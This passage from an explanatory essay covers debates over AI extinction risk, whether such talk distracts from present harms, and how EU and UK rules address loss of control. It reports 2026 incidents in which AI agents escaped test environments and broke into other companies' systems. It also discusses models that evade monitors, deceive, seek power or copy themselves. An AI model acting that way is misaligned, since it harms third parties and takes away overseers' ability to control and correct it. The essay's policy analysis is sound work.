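| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. The guests talked about present facts more than anything else, but these were seldom the root of their disagreements. Forecasts made up about a tenth of the discussion but a quarter of the root disagreements.

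LeCun and Yampolskiy are the researchers' main example. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so people can develop countermeasures as they have for earlier technologies. He imagines personal AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, with no second chance after a failure.

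Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They fundamentally disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether past countermeasures are any guide to a danger that allows no second attempt. Four other disagreements would disappear if they agreed on how fast AI will improve.

The comparison may still overstate how much they disagree. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee safety for ever. Someone could accept both, as most people do about flying. Their apparent disagreement over causes may come partly from the different timescales and safety standards they have in mind.

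The study has other limits. One host chose all the guests, and the reasons guests gave on air may not be the ones that persuaded them. Speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them, and conflicts over values could be more common than the reported 11.1%. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196, but this check did not cover how disagreements were sorted into types. Koçak and colleagues also pair guests who spoke as much as eight years apart, and an optimist in 2018 and a pessimist in 2026 might have agreed if they had been looking at the same AI.

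The dates matter because one of the optimists' most common arguments was that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and the progress of 2026 has made that forecast much harder to defend. Another, which LeCun often makes, was that AI lacks dangerous drives. The break-ins of July 2026 haven't settled that dispute, since LeCun can say that the agents showed no wish to dominate anybody, and Yampolskiy can reply that they didn't need such a wish to break in.

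## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object mainly to the attention that estimates of extinction get. In June 2023, shortly after the Statement on AI Risk appeared, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said the story of AI as an existential threat was a diversion, told by people who invest heavily in AI companies. An editorial in the journal Nature that month urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in 2024 that such talk "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". These critics are concerned about present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

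### The distraction argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Attention, money and legislators' time are scarce.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of them away from harms that AI already causes.
3. Those harms therefore last longer or get worse.
4. So talk of extinction does harm.

Few people dispute the first step. Richards and his co-authors defended it in Noema, adding that people take cues from one another about what to attend to. But the first step doesn't establish the second, because talk of extinction might take attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or draw more attention to AI as a whole. Suppose a parliament holds ten hearings a year on AI, eight of them on present harms. After a scare about extinction it holds twenty, twelve of them on present harms. Present harms now get four more hearings than before, even though their share has fallen from 80% to 60%.

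Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the second step in more detail by identifying four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

| Supposed effect | Assessment by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment soared, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
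| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | This could distract, but their power comes from their wealth and position |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | There is little evidence, and alarming the public would invite regulation |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Recent American measures also covered deepfakes, bias, fraud and job losses |

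They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction may occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, so critics may want to check the reasoning. It has a gap, because although a law against deepfakes shows that legislators haven't forgotten present harms, they might have passed more such laws if nobody had mentioned extinction.

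The third and fourth steps also overlook the possibility that talk of extinction is worth some harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, objects to dismissing extinction risk in favour of present risks. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A 0.01% chance of extinction, LeCun's ceiling, amounts to 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. That would justify diverting some attention from present harms, but only if the attention reduced the risk.

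In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic accepts that rogue agents deserve investigation, but argues that people have become so fixated on superintelligence that they forget the damage flawed AI is doing now. His main example, from a CNN report, is an American military analyst who used a chatbot in spring 2026 to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely described the cargo as including parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft had taken off to support a boarding operation before officials discovered the error and cancelled the operation.

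This is a good reason to worry about present AI, but it is hard to contrast with the risk of extinction, because Marcetic himself says that a war between the two countries could go nuclear and threaten humanity's survival.

### Whether companies promote fear for profit

Another charge is that AI companies spread the fear deliberately. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of exceptionally clever men whose inventions other people can't understand, and that calling those inventions dangerous flatters the inventors. He complains that journalists treated the warnings of Coxon and Hubinger as expert knowledge without asking where such claims come from.

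Companies could gain from talk of extinction. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors. Strict safety rules could also cost a small competitor proportionately more than a large company, which is what Sacks meant by "regulatory capture".

But many of the people giving the warning have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Russell and Bostrom made their names as academics, and MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), academics rather than politicians led the public debate in Sweden after ChatGPT's release. Ball could reply that outsiders have come to believe the industry's story, and he suspects that its leaders now believe it too. That doesn't explain why Turing, Wiener and Good worried about machines taking control decades before there was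 an AI industry.

Companies that sell today's AI also have an obvious commercial reason to play down future dangers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" crowd out nearer problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction by superintelligence "an absurd use of our time". Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually minimised the risks of their products. AI may be different, because its power is part of what customers pay for, but the comparison gives reason to doubt that companies always gain from fear.

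A speaker's motive doesn't determine whether a claim is true. A locksmith who warns of burglaries stands to profit, but we can check whether burglaries are rising by looking at crime figures. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, therefore propose a camp for people who think both that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

A speaker's motive matters when people have to take their word for something. Anyone can examine Omohundro's argument about the chess robot or the logs that AISI published, whoever benefits from them. But Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% rests partly on judgement and experience inside a company, which outsiders can't inspect. Readers can reasonably give such testimony less weight if the company gains from it, but they shouldn't treat it as evidence that the claim is false.

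### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best direct test of distraction is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential threats from AI, to read about its immediate harms or benefits, or to read nothing, as a control. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

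The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
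| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the many comparisons Hoes and Gilardi made. Only the increase in the first row has an adjusted P-value below 0.05, the threshold researchers usually use.

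Only the fall of 0.42 favours the distraction argument, and it narrowly misses the threshold. It didn't recur in the larger third study. The published figures for that study imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42 but not a small one.

A more important limit is that the experiments didn't test whether coverage of extinction displaces other news. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read about extinction with people who read no headlines at all. But a newspaper that leads with extinction may have dropped a story about a biased benefits system to make room for it, and its readers can't worry about a story they never saw. The experiments show only that reading about extinction doesn't displace people's other worries, at least in the short term.

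### What the public worries about

Polls from 2026 fit the experiments. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, from February and March, found that 41% of Americans worried that some technology would end the human race, but 84% worried about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. The questions covered all technology, not only AI.

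By late September, after the break-ins and Coxon's resignation, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two polls asked different questions, so the gap between 41% and 73% doesn't measure how much fear grew. Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March. If alarm about extinction had made people forget everyday harms, that share should have dropped.

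Even in September, when asked to choose, more people said their greater concern was humans using AI to do harm (52%) than autonomous agents (33%).

Most Americans want the government to deal with both kinds of problem. In a survey of 2,140 adults, also from late September, about eight in ten wanted it to give priority to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found in August, before the September scare, that worry about jobs was rising. In an international poll that GZERO Media (2026) described in June, job losses, loss of human control and misuse were all among the most common fears.

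In the US, fear of extinction has grown most on the side of politics that already worried more about discrimination, one of the main present harms. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. In the earlier YouGov poll, 70% of Democrats, who overlap heavily with liberals, worried about technology's effect on discrimination, compared with 44% of Republicans.

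Fear of extinction may not help campaigners much, though. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and colleagues argued in a November 2025 preprint that messages about extinction had failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rises more when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as threats to jobs and mental health. If that still holds after September 2026, people who want to prevent extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

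### Budgets and parliamentary time

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the Hoes and Gilardi experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This goes too far, because someone answering a poll can be very concerned about everything, while ministers with fixed budgets and committees with limited time have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the experiments more carefully, as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

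American state legislatures, by contrast, seem to pay more attention to present harms such as misinformation than to the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared state committees' reports on AI with academic research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the relevant papers. AI pursuing its own goals, or goals in conflict with human ones, came up in 48% of the papers but none of the reports.

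National parliaments also talk a great deal about ordinary harms. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analysed debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments and found that lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what members said about threats. But members are unlikely to bring up extinction when debating work, so this finding can't show how much time talk of extinction took from other subjects.

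The evidence on funding is older and comes from *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn’t Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023), which looked at grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ten American philanthropies then promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

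Thorstad cites a much larger sum for work on existential risk, the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received. The comparison shows that existential risk can attract a lot of money, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to fighting bias. A donor who fears extinction might have given it to pandemic research instead.

Grunewald also examined internet searches. Greater interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, but for most subjects there was no clear effect. The strongest sign of existential risk crowding out present harms was the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had said that domestic and existing international bodies were better placed to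 deal with bias and misinformation. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the existential-risk camp, calls each piece of evidence weak on its own.

Grunewald came to think that the disagreement over distraction mattered less than the one over the risks themselves. If everyone agreed on how likely and serious each danger was, they would largely agree on how much attention it deserved. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible will consider any time spent on it wasted, whatever the polls and grants show.

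### Joining the two agendas

Researchers in AI safety, which includes work on scheming and existential risk, seldom work with those in AI ethics, which concentrates on bias and other present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other.

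Several writers have tried to bring them together. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that it was a mistake to divide AI's problems into near-term and long-term, because the two are connected. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that these labels mix up how advanced the AI is, when its effects will occur, how certain they are and how extreme they would be.

Their criticism is easier to appreciate now. Christiano's "long-term" risk of takeover could arrive next year, while mass unemployment, usually counted as a near-term risk, might take decades. The false report about the Chinese ship involved an existing chatbot and an ordinary mistake, but its consequences could have been extreme. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk also spans both categories, since it builds up from present harms. Grunewald suggests separating well-established risks from speculative ones, which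 describes the disagreement better than dates do.

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed in 2023 separating the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk. Someone can think that a company talks about extinction for selfish reasons and still assess the danger on its merits. They feared that if the camps kept fighting, society might fail to manage either kind of risk. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) favours starting from research problems that both fields already share, and its analysis of 3,555 papers found several.

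Incident reporting is one safeguard that could help with both present harms and extinction risks. A law could require organisations to tell one agency about serious AI failures within three days. A hospital might report that its software has been giving some patients too low a priority, and an AI company might report that an agent has escaped from a test. The same staff could investigate both incidents and might find a common cause, such as people trusting a system's output without checking it.

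The wording of the law would decide whether it served both. If it covered only disasters that killed many people, the hospital wouldn't have to report. The company could keep quiet about an agent that escaped and hurt nobody if the law covered only harm to identifiable people. Reporting also depends on someone noticing the incident. OpenAI didn't know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so it couldn't have reported it then.

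Other safeguards compete for engineers' time. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data. This may make a model less likely to insult people or discriminate against them, but it would do little to reduce existential risk if, as some accounts hold, the danger comes from an agent that learns to pursue a high score regardless of the harm. Engineers who spend a month cleaning the data also have a month less to build monitors for agents.

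Regulators with limited staff face a similar choice. They could inspect only the largest models, which are the most likely to escape human control, but they would then miss a small hiring program that rejects thousands of qualified applicants. Inspecting every hiring program would leave fewer people to examine the largest models.

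## How the European Union regulates near-term and long-term risks

The European Union regulates both small hiring software and the largest AI models through one law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, treats it as product-safety law. Like EU rules on toys and lifts, it sets conditions for what companies may sell or use, and it mostly does not regulate research. This approach works well for hiring software but poorly for a model that causes harm before it is sold.

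### Four sets of rules

| Part of the Act | Examples | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, most emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use them |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, marking exams | Data checks, documentation and human oversight |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
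| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Documentation, plus risk management for the most advanced |

The rules on banned practices, high-risk uses and transparency depend on what a system is for, and they deal mainly with harm AI already does. Nearly everything in the Act about long-term risk is in the rules on general-purpose models, which depend on what a model can do. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a start-up builds a CV-screening tool on an OpenAI model, OpenAI has duties for the model and the start-up has duties for the tool.

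In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to ban AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the ban to systems intended for this purpose, and to systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because their makers haven't built in reasonable safeguards.

### What counts as systemic risk

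*Systemic risk* is the Act's category for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The definition, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, has three parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
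- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through the many products that other companies build on one model.

A model that could teach thousands of users to make a nerve agent would probably meet all three conditions. Bias in a hiring program would probably not meet the first, because much simpler software can discriminate too.

Regulators can't easily measure capabilities, so the Act also uses a number. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Engineers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

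training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 calculations, just below the threshold. Doubling the number of parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, well above it.

The Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market a "provider". A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

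It may need to do both. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk rules. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. If better methods now drive progress more than computing power does, as Kaplan argues, a dangerous model could eventually stay below the threshold.

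Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must:

- test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using them
- report serious incidents
- protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack.

The Act comes closest to addressing the fear of AI takeover in *Recital 110*. Recitals are introductory passages that explain a law's purpose without imposing duties. This one mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" alongside chemical and biological weapons and discriminatory content. It also refers to models that copy themselves or train other models, and to chain reactions that could affect "an entire city".

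Neither the Act nor the EU's safety code mentions extinction or superintelligence. Extinction would still count as harm to "society as a whole" on any reading, but the omission means companies have no specific duty to estimate the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 gives little detail about what a company should actually do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies it in a chapter on safety and security. Yoshua Bengio was among the chairs of the independent experts who wrote it. Signatories must always assess four risks:

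- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss doesn't have to be permanent. The Code lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-improvement, resistance to having goals changed and power-seeking. Companies that sign the Code have to look for these in their products. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted most of them from theory.

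A signatory first writes a framework that divides each of the four risks into measurable levels. For loss of control, a company might put a model at level 1 if it can't work unsupervised for more than an hour, at level 2 if it can work alone for a week, and at level 3 if it can also evade the company's monitors. At least one level must be beyond what the model can do now. The company describes the safeguards each level would require and estimates when its model will reach the next one.

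The company then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the process before going ahead. It must also plan for insider threats, which under the Code include AI models themselves.

The company sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. It usually has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. The company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. Each company sets its own standard of acceptable risk but has to justify it.

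Signatories also agree to deadlines for reporting serious incidents in which their models played a part.

| Consequence of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

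The same procedure therefore covers an escaped agent and a discriminatory chatbot. But the time limit starts only when the company learns that its model was involved.

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*.

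### Enforcement so far

The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council reported delays in preparing the technical standards companies would use to comply and in setting up the national bodies that would check compliance.

The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Providers have had to follow them since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to test it, require safeguards, impose fines, and restrict or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice", to be tried before it uses these powers.

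It began using them within about two months. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced on 9 October that the AI Office had requested information from providers of the most advanced models worldwide. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one subject was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

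Virkkunen named no companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Even if the Commission opens a formal investigation, a fine could take a long time. The Commission would first have to give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice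 could then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Whether the research exemption covers testing

The investigations may depend on a sentence in Article 2 that, in the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the break-ins because they happened during tests.

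The argument is weaker for models that were already on sale. OpenAI's incident involved both a released model and an unreleased one, so the exemption might cover only the unreleased one. OpenAI could reply that customers never had access to the unfiltered version it was testing. But when assessing risk, the Code generally treats all versions of a model as one, including versions with few or no safeguards.

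Other parts of the Act weigh against a broad exemption for unreleased models. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* shows that lawmakers wanted companies to evaluate their models "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". It would be odd for the Act to require tests before release but exempt a company that ran them recklessly. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

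The companies' lawyers could answer that these duties begin only once a model is on the market, and that the Commission may then ask what the developer did before release. On that reading, nobody could fine a company for an accident with a model it never released.

Article 2 also says that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents did reach the real world, but Anthropic's did so by mistake. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs, and an accident doesn't fit that definition well.

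A related dispute concerns models that companies use themselves but never sell. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal uses that doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A company that used an unreleased frontier model to write its software might therefore have to comply, while one that was only testing the model might not. That distinction is hard to apply in a laboratory where AI agents help to build and test their successors.

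The Commission appears to have a good case that the law covers released models, but a much less certain one that it covers unreleased models. The Code can't settle this question, because a voluntary agreement doesn't widen the scope of the law it is based on.

### Two cases

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications and marks down women because it learned from ten years of decisions by managers who preferred men. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* uses a similar tool to explain who has duties under the AI Act. The tool's developer is the *provider*, and a bank that uses it to choose staff is the *deployer*.

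Hiring is a high-risk use, so the developer would have to check the training data for bias, document how the program works and design it so that people can oversee it. The bank would have to tell applicants that it was using the program and assign a competent person to oversee it. National authorities enforce these rules.

The maximum fine for breaking them is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million. Small companies face whichever amount is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000.

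These duties do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the women have some protection, because EU law has prohibited sex discrimination in hiring for decades and data-protection law limits fully automated decisions. The Act adds a duty to look for the bias before it harms anyone. If the program also judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, it would probably break the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has applied since February 2025. The maximum fine would then rise to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

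Suppose a frontier model leaves its test environment, breaks into another company's computers and copies some files before engineers stop it. Article 55 applies because it requires the developer to assess and reduce the risk of an escape, keep its systems secure and report serious incidents. If the developer had signed the Code, it would have five days to report the breach after learning that its model was involved.

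The Commission enforces these rules through the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent violations at €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

| | Discriminatory hiring program | Escaped frontier model |
|---|---|---|
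| Rule | High-risk requirements | Article 55 and, for signatories, the Code |
| Enforcer | National authority | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Enforceable from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Main obstacle | The delay | The research exemption |

The maximum fines are the same, although the second developer's model could do far more damage. For that model, the Commission's power to restrict or recall it probably matters more than the fine. But the Commission can't recall a model that has copied itself to computers nobody has found.

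### Criticism from both sides

People who fear a catastrophe can object that the Act depends too much on models being placed on the market. Developers often use their strongest models internally for months before selling them, and an intelligence explosion would begin during that internal use. The Act contains no power to halt progress towards superintelligence as such, and a fine afterwards would be useless if the harm were irreversible.

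The Code's drafters share some of these concerns. They call their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but warn that legal gaps remain, including weak protection for whistleblowers. In July 2025 they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They thought the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at recruiting experts, even though it has no regulations to enforce.

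Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that policymakers still lack a shared and usable understanding of what "loss of control" means. The Code's definition is clear enough when a developer can't shut down a single model. It fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because a country might be technically able to switch off its AI but too dependent on it to do so. The Code mentions concentration of power and economic security only as examples for companies to consider.

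Other critics think the systemic-risk rules are too speculative. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Two honest companies could study the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and the AI Office would struggle to prove either wrong. The Code's response to this uncertainty is the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific data does not justify ignoring a serious risk.

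People who care most about present harms also complain that these harms get less attention. Signatories must always assess the four listed risks, while discrimination and privacy are among the examples they consider when identifying other risks. Enforcement also starts later for some present harms. The Commission can already fine the developer of an escaped model, but nobody can yet use the Act to fine the developer of a biased hiring program.

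The EU delayed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, because each use needs technical standards and national authorities in 27 member states, while one office in Brussels can supervise a handful of model developers. The delay is therefore weak evidence that long-term risks crowd out near-term ones. The same amendment also addressed a near-term risk by banning the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent.

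The criticism that the rules address speculative risks has also weakened somewhat since the drafters finished the Code in July 2025. The break-ins a year later involved two of the four listed risks at once, so the rules address something that can happen.

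## How the United Kingdom handles near-term and long-term risks

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Existing regulators deal with discrimination and the misuse of data under laws that mostly predate modern AI, and they can usually punish a company only after somebody has been harmed. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models if their developers agree. It can find a dangerous flaw before a model is released, but it can't make the developer fix it.

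### From Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that gave regulators five principles to apply to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge decisions. The white paper created no AI regulator and gave the principles no legal force. In June 2026 members of the House of Lords were still asking for a law to back the principles. One member quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that considers the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

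The white paper suited products that already had a regulator, such as medical software. It was less useful for a general-purpose model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because no regulator was responsible for such models. Sunak took up that problem at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Before the summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks to discuss, and encouraged companies to publish their safety policies.

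At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which covers both kinds of risk. It lists fairness, bias, privacy and human rights together as "critically important" issues and mostly leaves them to existing international bodies. A separate passage on frontier models warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recital 110 of the AI Act uses the same phrase about control. The declaration does not mention extinction. The signatories also called for urgent action on present harms, but nearly all the new work they agreed to do concerned frontier models.

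Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the same time. According to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), it was the first state-backed body of its kind. Its main job is to test new models before and after release. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

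The change separated security risks from rights issues, rather than prioritising long-term risks over near-term ones. AISI continued to work on loss of control, and it also took on fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse, which were already widespread. Other regulators became responsible for rights issues, such as a model that treats women unfairly.

Labour also promised in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By October 2026 it had introduced no such law. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some rules on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used the power.

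### The two cases under British law

Suppose a bank in London uses the hiring program that marks down women. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits this discrimination, so a rejected applicant can take the bank to an employment tribunal. If she produces facts that suggest discrimination, the bank has to prove it didn't discriminate. The data-protection regulator can also investigate, order the bank to stop using applicants' data unlawfully, and impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of £2 billion, the maximum would be £80 million.

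These laws apply now, whereas the AI Act's duties for hiring tools don't start until December 2027. But they depend heavily on the applicant suspecting a problem, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) points out that people often don't know an AI system has affected them. The committee of MPs and peers calls the law "patchy and confused" and thinks developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers. In this example, the bank could pay for a fault that the developer introduced and was better placed to find. The committee's 20 recommendations include duties on developers to look for such problems and a ban on software that infers people's emotions, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

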